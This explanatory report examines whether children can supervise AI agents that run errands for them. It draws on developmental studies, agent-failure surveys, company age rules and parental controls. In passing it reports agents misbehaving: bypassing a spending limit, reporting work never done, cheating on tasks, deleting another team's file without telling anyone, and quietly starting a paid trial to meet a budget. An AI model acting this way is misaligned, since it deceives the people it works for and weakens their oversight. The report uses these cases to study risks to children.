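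These answers are not quite judgements of blame, because the researchers didn't ask who should apologise or pay for the damage, and children could not choose the programmer as the person responsible. In the closest evidence, from Danovitch and Alzahabi, preschoolers attributed a computer's mistakes to its lack of knowledge. This suggests that young children look for the fault in the machine first.

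A better test would let children divide the blame. Researchers could describe an agent that buys Sam the wrong size of T-shirt because Sam typed the wrong size, because a programmer made a mistake, or because a shop paid to have that shirt chosen. They could then ask whether Sam, the programmer, the shop or the agent should put it right.

### Whose intentions lie behind an agent?

An agent's behaviour can reflect the wishes of several people at once. If it buys Sam an expensive craft kit, the purchase looks the same whether the child asked for "something really good", the developer built the agent to favour shops with fast delivery, or a seller paid to have its kit recommended.

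An AI agent can serve a child and a seller at the same time, so the child has to consider who else it might be helping. This makes helpfulness harder to judge than in the model by Shafto and colleagues, where a single speaker is either trying to help the child or not.

Suppose a shop sells five equally good craft kits, and one seller may be paying for recommendations. An agent with no sponsor picks that seller's kit one time in five, while a sponsored agent picks it four times in five. A child who starts out thinking the agent is as likely as not to be sponsored should be 80% sure that it is after seeing it pick that kit once, and 94% sure after seeing it do so twice. But a child who has never considered that an agent might be sponsored cannot make this inference, however many purchases they see, and may conclude instead that the agent likes the kit.

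The Robovie study suggests that children often overlook the people behind a machine, even when someone suggests that they are there. Hoehl and colleagues point out that developers usually design social robots and digital assistants to seem like trustworthy social agents. This may make children more likely to overlook those people, because a friendly voice draws attention to the machine and away from the company that chose the voice.

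Stefania Druga and Amy Ko had children train their own machine-learning models and use them in programs. According to Ozturk and colleagues, the children became more sceptical about what devices could do and began to attribute agency to the programmers instead of the machine. Children probably see the programmer's role more clearly after building a model themselves.

Programmers may choose an AI agent's training data, tools and limits without foreseeing how it will carry out a particular errand. A child who learns that "the programmers did it" may therefore still need to learn that an agent can do things its programmers never intended. Training a simple model would also not necessarily teach a child to suspect an advertiser.

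### A friend or a mere tool?

Children can mistake an AI product for a friend, or they can make the opposite mistake and see only a tool when the system can pursue a goal in unwanted ways.

There is more evidence for the first mistake. Of the children who met Robovie, 77% said it could be their friend, and 57% said they could trust it with a secret. People were operating the robot, but 81% of the children denied that a person was controlling it, so at least 38% must have trusted it with a secret without knowing about the operators. A secret told to a commercial product might reach a company instead.

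Children also call toys friends, so a child who calls a machine a friend isn't necessarily mistaken. In the gold-mining game, children said they felt closer to a human friend than to the robot, although they trusted the two about equally. *Young Children's Perception and Interaction with Intelligent Agents*, a review of 80 studies of children aged 3 to 8, found that children sometimes think machines have as much of a mind as people or animals do. It also warns against assuming that trusting a machine is always good for a child. The harm depends on what the child does because of that trust, such as sharing a secret or leaving a mistake uncorrected.

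The evidence that children see agents only as tools is indirect. As children get older, they more often say that machines have to do what they are programmed to do. One 7-year-old explained that a Roomba "has to move no matter what", which is a reasonable thing to say about a Roomba. "It had to" was also a sensible answer in the experiment's harmless examples, because someone had programmed each machine to do one particular thing. No known study has asked children to predict how an agent might reach a goal in a way nobody specified.

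An agent without feelings can still cause this kind of problem. Suppose a child tells one to get the present to Sam for no more than 20 dollars, including delivery. The agent finds a kit for 19 dollars and avoids the delivery charge by starting a free trial of the shop's membership. This keeps to the budget, so a child who checks only whether the agent followed the instruction will find nothing wrong until the shop charges the first membership fee.

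## Can a child supervise an agent that acts for them?

No known study has had minors supervise a working AI agent. The youngest people in a comparable study were university students. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used an agent that could send emails, write files and run commands by itself. All had used ChatGPT, but they had little experience of handing a task to an agent. Any answer about a 10-year-old has to come from studies of the separate skills that supervision requires.

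To supervise an agent, a child has to state the goal, understand any request for permission, follow what the agent is doing, notice errors, and stop the agent or repair the damage. How much each task matters depends on the agent's autonomy level. A child in the role of approver relies heavily on understanding the request, for example, while a child in the role of observer has only a log and an off-switch.

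### How well do adults supervise agents?

Adults miss mistakes too, so it would be unfair to compare children with a supervisor who catches every one. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents and sorted the failures into 23 types. They counted cases where an agent did a task in a way its user did not expect, such as going beyond the request or reporting work it had not done. They left out tasks that were too hard for the agent.

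They then described the failures to 73 experienced users. Between 14 and 17 people considered each type and said whether it had happened to them. The table applies six of the types to the birthday errand.

| Type of failure | How it might look in the birthday errand | Adults who had experienced this type |
|---|---|---|
| Giving way to the user despite the evidence | The child insists that Sam lives at number 12, and the agent agrees although the contact list gives 21 | 15 of 17 |
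| Sounding more certain than it should | The agent promises delivery by Saturday, although the shop gives no date | 13 of 17 |
| Running on without making progress | It keeps comparing craft kits and never chooses one | 11 of 17 |
| Getting round a safety control | It switches off a spending limit that blocks the purchase | 5 of 17 |
| Passing the check but missing the point | It buys an empty gift box, which costs less than 20 dollars | 4 of 17 |
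| Exposing private information | It gives Sam's address to a seller who doesn't need it | 1 of 14 |

The failures at the bottom may be more common than reported, because people can't report a failure they never noticed. Participants generally expected the types of failure they considered more serious to be harder to notice. Failures that were both serious and hard to notice included bypassing a safety control, taking a consequential step without asking, and reporting actions the agent had never taken.

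Participants rated written scenarios, so their ratings measure what experienced users expect, not how many failures they would catch. They were better prepared than most adults, since 45% worked in software engineering and 32% in research. But when Mittal and colleagues first asked them to recall a failure, only 36 of the 73 described a specific one. A parent who asks a child whether the agent has ever made mistakes may hear about very few of them.

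### Stating the goal

Before giving an instruction, a child has to decide what to hand over. *Who's the Boss?* (Pu, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reports a 75-minute design session with 17 children aged 6 to 9 about when a robot should take control, share it or yield. The children resisted robot control over matters that adults usually regulate, and over anything involving their own skill or self-expression. They were more open to it where they felt less competent. They also sometimes accepted a robot's control in place of an adult's, because they thought a robot had less authority than a person.

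How much independence children accepted from a robot also depended on its role. They allowed a teacher robot to act on its own, expected a classmate robot to behave like an equal, and expected a robot they were mentoring to defer to them. If they treat software the same way, they might give an agent more freedom when a company calls it a "coach" than when the company calls it a "helper".

Adults make some similar distinctions. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 tasks that an agent might do. They were more willing to hand over travel and communication tasks than health tasks, and less willing to hand over a task if they thought they would lose a source of personal fulfilment. Many wanted the agent to do most of the work while they kept the final say. Both studies asked people what they would want, and people may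 behave differently when an agent offers to save them time.

The children's preferences make supervision harder. If children give up control where they feel least competent, they will hand over the tasks in which they are least likely to notice a mistake. For example, a 7-year-old who is proud of her drawing might make a birthday card herself and let the agent work out the postage.

The child then has to say what matters, which takes some planning. Even the 13- to 15-year-olds in the French classroom study often sent the chatbot incomplete questions that someone had suggested. Adults can help younger children by asking them questions. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (2025) describes a seven-week study with 23 Brazilian participants (children aged 9 to 11, their parents and their teachers). The researchers used what they learned to write chatbot conversation plans that copy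 how parents guide children through homework.

An agent could do the same by asking "How much can you spend, including delivery?" before it starts. Answering that question is easier for a child than thinking of it. But the child depends on the agent to ask about everything important, and few developers would think to have it ask whether the child minds being signed up for a free trial.

### Understanding a permission request

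To judge a request for permission, a child first has to notice if she doesn't understand it. Voysey and colleagues point out that children are still developing metacognitive abilities such as judging their own understanding. The psychologist Ellen Markman demonstrated this in 1977 by giving children in the first three grades of American primary school instructions, such as how to play a game, that left out something essential. She asked the children to help her improve them. The youngest, aged about 6, often did not realise that anything was missing until they tried to follow the instructions.

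A child can't try out a payment in the same way, because trying it means actually making the payment. Mittal and colleagues suggest that agents could offer a "dry run", a preview of the whole task before any of it takes effect. This might help a young child more than a better-written question, since Markman's youngest participants found the gap by going through the steps.

Children also find some risks easier to understand than others. In 2019, Jun Zhao and colleagues reported on focus groups with 29 British children aged 6 to 10. The children could explain the danger of sharing too much information or revealing a real name online, but they were less aware of online tracking and of promotions in games. A child of that age might question an agent's request to send Sam's address to a stranger but approve one to "personalise your offers".

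If the child doesn't understand the request, an approval step only delays the agent's mistake by a few seconds. For the step to work, the request has to show the mistake, and the child has to read that part, recognise that it is wrong and say no. The percentages in this table are invented, and each assumes the earlier conditions have been met.

| What has to happen | Adult | Child |
|---|---|---|
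| The request shows the mistake | 90% | 90% |
| The person reads that part | 95% | 70% |
| The person recognises the mistake | 95% | 60% |
| The person says no | 98% | 80% |
| All four (the figures above multiplied together) | 80% | 30% |

Together, the child's figures mean that 70% of mistakes go uncaught, though none of the figures looks very bad alone. Making sure she reads everything would raise the share caught from 30% to only 43%, because she would still fail to recognise many mistakes.

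The limit in the first row applies to adults as well as children. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) concerns agents on long tasks, which can make important choices that the user never sees, including assumptions they make when their instructions are incomplete. If the agent asks "Pay 19 dollars for this craft kit?" without mentioning the free trial, a careful adult would also say yes.

An agent that asks a child for approval might make the child less careful, because children in Flanagan and colleagues' gold-mining game trusted a robot more when it asked for help.

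### Following progress

Supervising an agent is difficult even for adults. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), adults supervised a web agent on pages with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or default settings that favour the seller. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for these designs when supervising the agent. But they concentrated on the agent's chosen path and noticed less of the rest of the page. They also had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its live actions, which the screen showed side by side. A 9-year-old who reads slowly would have even less time to check the rest of the page.

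An easier method is to check the work afterwards. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 professional software developers, who mostly gave their agents small tasks. This let them choose whether to watch live and made the results easier to review later. A birthday errand is also small, but the child has to review it before the payment goes through.

A record of the agent's actions could help the child remember them. Children use aids for thinking from an early age, and they get better at judging when they need one. In 2020, Kristy Armitage, Adam Bulley and Jonathan Redshaw published two experiments with 258 children aged 4 to 11, who could solve a puzzle by rotating a picture in their heads or by turning it on a turntable. Even the youngest used the turntable more when the mental rotation was harder. In the second experiment, turning the picture by hand was sometimes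 unnecessary, and older children were more likely to do it only when it helped.

Children had a reason to use the aid with the turntable puzzle because the puzzle felt difficult. An errand can feel easy even when it has gone wrong, so a child may never open the log. Mittal and colleagues recommend that agents organise their updates around the user's goals, instead of listing every action in order, and provide evidence such as screenshots. An agent acting for a child could show the present, Sam's full name and the total price on one screen before payment, without being asked.

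### Noticing an error

A child who knows Sam can see that a rattle is the wrong present for him, but she would have to know his new address to notice that the agent is using an old one. Even when she knows enough to spot a mistake, she may go along with the agent.

In *Children conform, adults resist* (2018), Vollmer, Read and colleagues tested this with 43 British children aged 7 to 9. In each of 18 rounds, a child said which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. About half the children did this alone. The others answered after three small Nao robots, which all gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the rounds.

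The children were less accurate in the 12 rounds where the robots were wrong if they had heard the robots' answers, but not in the six rounds where the robots were right. Of the children's wrong answers in those 12 rounds, 74% matched the robots' answer. With two wrong lines to choose from, random mistakes would have matched it about half the time.

In the same experiment with 60 adults, human peers swayed the participants but robots did not. Vollmer and colleagues did not test children with human peers, so the experiment can't show whether robots influence children more or less than people do. The children may also have been deferring to the adult experimenter, who presented the robots as fellow participants. A single agent on a phone might exert less pressure than three robots around a table.

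Questionnaires can exaggerate this kind of influence. In *Who will you imitate?*, children played an imitation game at school with a Nao robot that sometimes made odd movements. They reported copying the robot more than the video recordings showed, perhaps because they thought that was the right answer. Vollmer and colleagues avoided this problem by recording the children's choices directly.

Teenagers may notice an error and then let a machine persuade them to accept it. In *Persuasion, pride and prejudice* (González-Oliveras, Engwall and Majlesi, 2026), 22 students at a Swedish school, with an average age of 16.5, solved a geometry problem with a robot. In the last part, one angle was twice the size of another, but the robot claimed that it was four times the size. All the students had produced evidence for the right answer, but three accepted the robot's answer immediately, 11 accepted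 it after a debate, and eight did not accept it.

The robot's arguments were fluent because an operator secretly chose them from a script. The students came from one class, 19 of them were boys, and no comparison group went without the robot's arguments, so 14 out of 22 is not a reliable estimate for teenagers in general. The result is still a reason for caution about agents that explain themselves, because a teenager who objects to a wrong present might back down if the agent replies with three plausible reasons for buying it.

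### Stopping and repairing

Children seem better at responding to a failure once they know about it. In *Calling for Backup* (Parreira, Rocha and colleagues, 2026), 59 children aged 8 to 10 in Portugal asked a robot named Simon to call a researcher back into the room. Simon replied three times in a row that it didn't understand.

The children repeated the request, simplified it or made it more specific. They also changed their tone, and some added "please". As the failures continued, children increasingly stopped talking to the robot or looked for the researcher, although Simon had told them not to stand up yet. Adults in an earlier version of the experiment mostly tried to solve the problem themselves.

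Looking for an adult is a sensible response to a faulty machine, particularly when the child can't cancel an order or reach the seller. A developer could make this easier by adding a button that pauses the agent and contacts a parent. However, the robot announced each failure, so the experiment tests how children repair a problem, not whether they notice one. An agent that sends a parcel to the wrong house may instead report that the errand is complete.

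The failures did not significantly change how the children rated Simon's competence or how much they trusted it, but in the word game with Anne and Nao, trust fell after two mistakes. This may be because Simon never said anything false, whereas a child who followed a wrong answer in the word game got the word wrong too. Simon's failures also lasted only about 36 seconds on average, and the children lost nothing because of them.

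Children may be less likely to object when a machine moves on. Earlier in the session, Simon interrupted some of the children by asking a new question before they had answered the last one. The researchers could analyse 25 of these children, and 21 of them went straight to the new question without acknowledging the interruption. Children might be just as unlikely to object if an agent went on to payment while they were still describing what Sam likes.

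### How many mistakes get through?

The expected number of mistakes that a supervisor misses depends on how many tasks the agent does, how often it makes mistakes and what share of them the supervisor fails to catch:

uncaught errors = tasks × error rate × share missed

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent does 50 errands and makes a mistake in 4% of them. A supervisor who catches 80% of mistakes, like the adult in the approval table, misses 0.4 mistakes on average (50 × 0.04 × 0.2). One who catches 30%, like the child, misses 1.4 (50 × 0.04 × 0.7). For the child to miss only 0.4, the agent's error rate would have to fall to about 1.1%.

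A more reliable agent doesn't necessarily lead to fewer uncaught mistakes, because people may use it more. If the error rate falls from 4% to 2% but the child delegates 200 errands instead of 50, the agent will make an average of 4 mistakes instead of 2, and she will miss an average of 2.8 of them.

The formula counts all mistakes equally, so it can hide the worst ones. Suppose 3% of errands go wrong in a minor way, such as the wrong colour of wrapping paper, and 1% in a serious way, such as giving Sam's address to a dishonest seller. A child who catches 40% of the minor mistakes and none of the serious ones catches 30% of all mistakes. Out of 50 errands, she misses 0.9 minor mistakes and 0.5 serious ones on average. If the experienced users in the study by Mittal and colleagues are right that serious failures are harder to notice, an overall catch rate will make supervision look safer than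 it is.

Real agents differ greatly in how often they misbehave. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a figure of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one example, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

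These percentages don't belong in the formula as they stand, because they measure cheating rather than honest mistakes and the scenarios are not a sample of children's errands. The three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a brand name is a poor guide to an agent's conduct.

### From trusting answers to supervising actions

In the naming experiments, children by age 4 or 5 often prefer an accurate machine to an inaccurate one, so they must be able to notice errors in what a machine tells them. This might suggest that they could supervise an agent by noticing errors in what it does and then stopping it.

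But the children in those experiments already knew the names of the familiar objects, so they could tell when a machine was wrong. Judging an action is also harder than judging an answer, because a child has to consider not only whether the agent's information is true but also whether she authorised the action, what it will cost and whether anyone can undo it. For example, an agent can report every fact correctly and still send a private message to the wrong person.

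Children who notice a mistake may also say nothing, as most did when Robovie complimented them on orange shoes that they weren't wearing.

Experiments about answers could also underestimate children, because a wrong answer in a game rarely matters. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* describes an experiment by Corriveau and Harris in which children sided with a group of adults who had pointed to the wrong line. When the same children had to choose the longest line to build a bridge for a toy rabbit, they relied on what they saw. A child who repeats a robot's mistake in a game might likewise refuse to let an agent send her friend a present he would hate. But she couldn't tell which of two addresses is her friend's just by looking at them, the way the children could judge the lines.

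## Who supervises the agent if the child cannot?

If a child can't tell which of two addresses is her friend's, someone else has to check the address before the agent sends the parcel. That could be a parent at the same screen, or one whose linked account can change the child's settings. A company can also bar minors from using its agent, or build the agent to wait for a person before it pays.

### Which companies let minors use their agents?

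Google reserves its agents for adults. Early in 2026 it offered Gemini Agent, which could book restaurants and draft email replies. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* required users to be at least 18 and excluded supervised accounts, which parents manage for their children. According to Google, the same minimum age applies to Gemini Spark, a newer agent that can also run tasks on a schedule, and to auto browse, which lets Gemini operate websites in Chrome. Families can share many of Google's paid AI features, but each person who uses auto browse must still be at least 18.

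Parents can let a child under 13 use Gemini as a chatbot through Family Link, Google's parental-control app, and Google emails them when the child first uses it. Children under 13 can't use Keep Activity, a setting that Spark requires, so they couldn't run Spark even if Google dropped the age limit.

Anthropic goes further and excludes minors from its chatbot as well. *Age assurance on Claude* explains that the company disables accounts that appear to belong to a minor, and restores them if the holder passes an age check. But minors may still use Anthropic's models inside other companies' products. Anthropic asks organisations that serve minors to take measures such as verifying ages, filtering content, monitoring for problems and teaching safe use. None of these examples specifically concerns an agent that spends money or sends messages, so whether such an agent pauses before acting may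 depend on the organisation that built the product.

OpenAI lets teenagers use its agent, ChatGPT Work, which can run code and visit websites. Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot, can also carry out tasks, and it is open to anyone aged 13 or over, with a higher minimum in some countries. Microsoft's guidance for young people sets no separate age for using Copilot to carry out tasks, but in 2025 the company warned that extra age limits might apply to experimental features.

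Meta's main restrictions for teenagers apply to chatbots with invented personalities, not to agents. In October 2025, Meta announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with these characters. In January 2026, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters while it built a new version. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that a New Mexico court ordered Meta in August 2026 to overhaul its protections for teenagers, including those involving AI chatbots.

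| Company | Can minors use its agent? | What can a parent control? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Teenagers can use ChatGPT Work | The agent's network access, its cloud browser and the hours of use |
| Google | No, Spark and auto browse are for adults | Whether a child under 13 can use the Gemini chatbot |
| Microsoft | Copilot is open from age 13, but experimental features may have higher limits | Access to Copilot, hours of use and some features, such as voice mode |
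| Anthropic | No, Claude is for adults | Nothing, because minors can't have accounts |

An adults-only rule is simple, and it means the company doesn't have to design an agent that a 13-year-old can supervise. But a minor who uses an agent anyway will probably be using an adult's account, with an adult's settings.

### What do adults-only agents leave to the adult?

These companies expect a lot of supervision even from adult users. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps* says Spark should ask for confirmation before it sends a message, changes the user's data, buys something or submits a web form. Google adds that these safeguards can fail and that the user's active supervision is the most important protection.

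According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, auto browse may hand the task back to the user to complete a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. In the birthday errand, this would give a person a chance to notice that free delivery depends on a trial membership. But Google warns that the agent might buy something without permission or report that it has finished when it hasn't. Google holds the user responsible for such mistakes, including unexpected purchases.

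An agent can also ask for approval in a way that discourages checking. Gemini Agent listed its planned tasks and let the user confirm them one by one or all at once. A parent in a hurry could approve a payment and a message to Sam's family with the same tap.

Scheduled tasks separate approval from action even further. According to Microsoft's *Using Copilot Tasks*, Copilot may ask for the necessary approvals when a user sets up a recurring task, so that the task can later run unattended. Suppose a parent approves a weekly order of school snacks, and the agent gets 4% of orders wrong. Over a year it will make about two mistakes (52 × 0.04) without asking anyone again. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the parent changes from an approver to an observer after the first week.

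Stopping an agent can also be harder than it looks. Spark can use the browser on the user's own computer or a remote one that Google runs. If the user presses the stop button in Chrome's side panel, Spark stops browsing there but may try to finish the task another way, such as through the remote browser. To cancel the task completely, the user has to press a separate stop button in Spark itself, so a parent called to help a child needs to know which button to press.

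### What can a parent with a linked account do?

OpenAI offers parents more control over an agent than the other companies in the table, because it's the only one that clearly lets teenagers use agents. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* describes how a parent or a teenager can invite the other to link accounts. The parent can then manage about a dozen settings, which the teenager can't change while the accounts are linked.

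Two of the settings apply specifically to ChatGPT Work, and both are on by default. "Codex network access" controls whether code that the agent runs can connect to online services. "Cloud browser" controls whether the agent can visit public websites with its built-in browser. Turning off "Codex network access" doesn't affect search, plugins, apps or the cloud browser, so a parent who wants to keep the agent offline can't rely on that setting alone. A parent can also set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, including Work.

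Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* suggests that parents can probably ignore the two agent switches for now, because its writer doubts that most teenagers will use ChatGPT Work. That may be right, although no known survey has tested it. Turning the switches off has no downside if a teenager never uses the agent, while leaving them on could matter a great deal if the teenager does.

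A linked parent can decide in advance whether the agent may browse, but can't see the teenager's conversations or activity as they happen, and so can't notice that an errand is going wrong or stop it. OpenAI's list of controls also includes no spending limit and no way to approve individual actions. If a 15-year-old asks ChatGPT Work to find a present for Sam, the parent can only allow the browser for everything or block it for everything.

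When a parent asks ChatGPT to change a teenager's settings, such as by turning off the cloud browser, ChatGPT shows the change and waits for the parent to allow or deny it. OpenAI could use a similar approval step for a teenager's purchases.

There are good reasons not to let parents read everything. A teenager may want to ask about sex, or about trouble at home, without a parent finding out. But a record of an agent's actions could be much narrower than a record of its conversations. A parent could see that the agent is about to spend 19 dollars at a particular shop and send the parcel to Sam, but not what the teenager wrote about Sam.

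Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager unlinks them, OpenAI notifies the parent, but the parent loses control of the settings and stops receiving safety notifications. A teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, so when a teenager lives in two homes, one parent may be supervising the weekend without access to the controls.

### How does a company know that a user is a minor?

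Rules for minors work only if the company knows who is a minor. Asking for a date of birth is easy, but some children give a false one or use an account that a parent set up, so companies also get age information from devices or estimate age from how people use the product.

Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that new laws in some US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the result with developers. Microsoft now passes age information from Windows to other companies' software. *Safe Participation Framework* (Jackson and Benn, 2026) presents this as a way to give developers reliable information while collecting less personal data. But a parent may have entered the age in a family account years earlier, and a mistake could affect every app that relies on it.

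OpenAI also uses *age prediction*, a model that estimates whether an account's user is under 18. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists signals the model uses, including how long the account has existed, when the user is usually active, how their use changes over time and their stated age. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general conversation topics. If the model estimates that a user is under 18, or its estimate is uncertain, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens, a version with extra protections.

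If OpenAI wrongly moves an adult to the teenage version, they can verify their age through another company, Persona, with a selfie, an identity document or, in some places, both. Persona deletes these within seven days.

Any age-prediction system will miss some minors or mistake some adults for minors, and adjusting it to catch more minors tends to misclassify more adults. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 of every 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and the system correctly identifies 90% of them but mistakes 5% of adults for minors. It will miss 10 minors and move 45 adults to the teenage version. If OpenAI made the system more cautious, it might identify 97% of minors but mistake 15% of adults. It would then miss only 3 minors, but 135 adults would have to prove their age or accept the restrictions. Missing a minor matters more when the product can take actions for the user as well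 as chat.

Age prediction matters most for minors who registered as adults, because OpenAI automatically gives the teenage version to people who state an age from 13 to 17. It has limited use for matching an agent's autonomy to a child's age, because it estimates only whether someone is under 18 and can't by itself distinguish a 16-year-old from a 10-year-old who shouldn't have an account. Shared accounts are another problem, since a parent who works on one all day and a child who uses it after school produce a single pattern of use.

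### Did the protections work in tests?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the product's protections as part of the default experience, including break reminders and safety notifications for linked parents. The notifications cover serious concerns about self-harm, signs of disordered eating, and accounts deactivated over conversations about violence. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, told Engadget that employees review all flagged content first and that the company aims to notify parents within an hour.

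In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had tested ChatGPT in July and early August. After the launch it repeated the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts, running more than 4,000 prompts in total.

Some protections worked, including ChatGPT's refusal to take part in explicit sexual roleplay. But after the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than a quarter of the cases where the Institute thought it should have. It also fell below the Institute's 95% standard on three of the five most severe types of harm.

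Parent notifications did not work as most parents would probably expect. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no parent account received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. The Institute infers that alerts depend on an account's history, not on how serious a particular message is.

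OpenAI had cautioned that its notifications are not real-time monitoring and may miss some concerns, so the result does not contradict its written description. The result is harder to reconcile with the aim of notifying parents within an hour, unless that hour starts only when the system flags something. A parent who receives no notification could easily assume that nothing is wrong, and the Institute warns about this kind of false confidence.

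Age prediction, which is meant to find minors using accounts registered to adults, also failed in the Institute's tests. Testers used such accounts over many days, and OpenAI never moved any of them to the teenage version, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

We can't tell from the tests how many real minors the system misses. Testers may not use ChatGPT at the same hours as teenagers, or for as long, and OpenAI's system relies partly on these usage patterns. OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction is imperfect. If the system needs weeks of ordinary use to identify a 13-year-old, an agent could make many purchases in the meantime.

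Other changes to ChatGPT between the July and September rounds could also have affected the results, which weakens the comparison. This matters less for the overall rating, which describes how the product behaved after the launch, whatever the cause.

The Institute receives money from philanthropy and from industry, including makers of some of the products it evaluates, and says it has complete editorial independence. Funding from a company could give the Institute a reason to be lenient with that company or harsh with a competitor. Publishing the test prompts and replies would let others check its conclusions.

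The Institute's headline findings are about conversations and don't show whether ChatGPT Work handles a teenager's money or contacts safely. OpenAI's alerts are mostly about conversations too. The disordered-eating alerts don't cover Work, and no alert category includes a wrong purchase or a message to the wrong person. Even if every alert worked perfectly, a parent wouldn't be alerted if the agent gave Sam's address to a dishonest seller.

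### Do parents use controls like these?

Optional controls help only the families that turn them on, and on social media few families have done so. In January 2024 Evan Spiegel, the head of Snap, told a US Senate committee that about 400,000 of the roughly 20 million American teenagers on Snapchat, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent's. The same month, The Washington Post reported that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision turned on by the end of 2022, and that few of the parents using it had changed any settings.

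Parents may use AI controls more, since many worry about chatbots. But they first have to know that their child has an account, and the Pew survey suggests that some parents don't. Parents who think their child doesn't use AI are unlikely to look for an agent's browser switch.

The low figures make the default settings important. If 5% of parents link an account and a fifth of those turn off the agent's browser, it will be off for 1% of teenagers. If OpenAI turned the browser off by default and the same share of linked parents turned it on, it would be on for only 1%. We could not infer what parents want from either result, because most of them would never have made a choice.

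The evidence on whether parental controls work is mixed. In 2018 Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash found that internet filters did little to keep adolescents from seeing sexual material. They estimated that between 17 and 77 households would have to use a filter for one young person to avoid such material. A later review by Mariya Stoilova, Monica Bulger and Sonia Livingstone found that some studies of parental controls reported benefits, some reported harms and some reported no effect. Strict controls may damage trust between parents and children.

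These studies are about content and screen time, and limits on an agent may be easier to enforce. A filter has to classify millions of pages, many of them ambiguous, while a payment of 19 dollars is either over a limit or not, so a spending cap could work well even if content filters don't. A cap wouldn't stop the agent from sending a present to the wrong Sam, though, because the present would cost the same.

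### Could a parent approve each order?

Online shops had to solve a simpler version of this problem before AI agents existed. In October 2017 Amazon began letting Americans aged 13 to 17 place orders with their own login. For each order, the parent got a message with the item, price, delivery address and payment method, and could approve it by replying. Parents who didn't want to check every order could set a spending limit, and orders below it went through automatically.

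Apple has a similar system called Ask to Buy. When a child in a family group tries to get an app or other digital item from Apple, an adult receives a request and can accept or refuse it on their own device.

Both systems involve the parent while a mistake is still easy to fix. The parent doesn't have to watch the child shop or read anything private, and the child can do most of the work. For the birthday errand, such a message would let a parent notice a toy meant for a toddler, a price of 45 dollars, or an address on the other side of the country.

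Order approval would be harder to apply to an agent that can visit any website. Amazon and Apple can hold an order until a parent approves it because they control their own checkouts, but an agent may use hundreds of shops that have no connection to the parent's account. The approval step would have to be in the agent itself and cover more than payments, because filling in a form can reveal Sam's address before anybody buys anything.

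A parent would need to see the same details on one screen as a child would, including the full address and any subscription. A parent who receives ten requests a day may stop reading them, so an agent should ask only before steps that are hard to undo.

Spending limits can reduce the number of approval requests, but price is only one sign of risk. An 8-dollar order from an unknown seller could do more damage than a 40-dollar order from a shop the family uses every week. The family might reasonably let the agent buy from that shop without asking, but require approval for any new seller, address or subscription.

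### What if the household shares one agent?

All these controls depend on the child having their own account. If a parent leaves Spark open on the family laptop, it will ask for confirmation before each browsing task, but a 9-year-old may be the one who answers.

A child can easily trigger a purchase through a voice assistant. In January 2017 American news organisations reported that a 6-year-old girl in Dallas had talked to her family's Amazon Echo about a dollhouse and cookies. An expensive dollhouse and several pounds of cookies then arrived at the house. When a television presenter in San Diego repeated the girl's request on air, viewers complained that their own speakers had tried to order dollhouses.

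The speakers responded to the words without checking whether the person saying them had permission to spend money. Amazon already let customers require a spoken code for purchases, but customers had to set this up themselves. These incidents show that a system can mistake a child's conversation, or the sound of a television, for an adult's order. They don't show how often children buy things by accident.

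An approval step on a shared agent therefore has to check who is approving. It could send the request to the parent's phone, or ask for a code or fingerprint before the agent pays. A simple "yes" on the same screen protects a household when the agent misunderstands a request, but not when a child deliberately orders something and then approves the purchase.

Agents that wait for a price to fall can also buy at the wrong time. In November 2025 Amazon added a feature to its shopping assistant, Rufus, that automatically buys an item when its price falls to a level the customer has chosen, and then notifies them. Suppose a child uses a parent's account to set a target of 15 dollars on a craft kit for Sam's birthday. The purchase might happen three weeks later, after the birthday, and the parent may not know why a craft kit is on its way. An agent could avoid this by giving every standing instruction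 an end date and asking again before it buys.

Advertising adds the advertiser's interests to the household's. OpenAI doesn't show advertisements in accounts it has placed in the teenage version. Microsoft may show them to young people in Copilot, based on the current conversation but not on other information about the user. Amazon has sold audio advertisements that let a listener add the product to a basket by speaking to Alexa. If an agent could go straight from an advertisement to a purchase, a child would have almost no time to wonder who was paying for the suggestion, and a parent would have no time to notice it.

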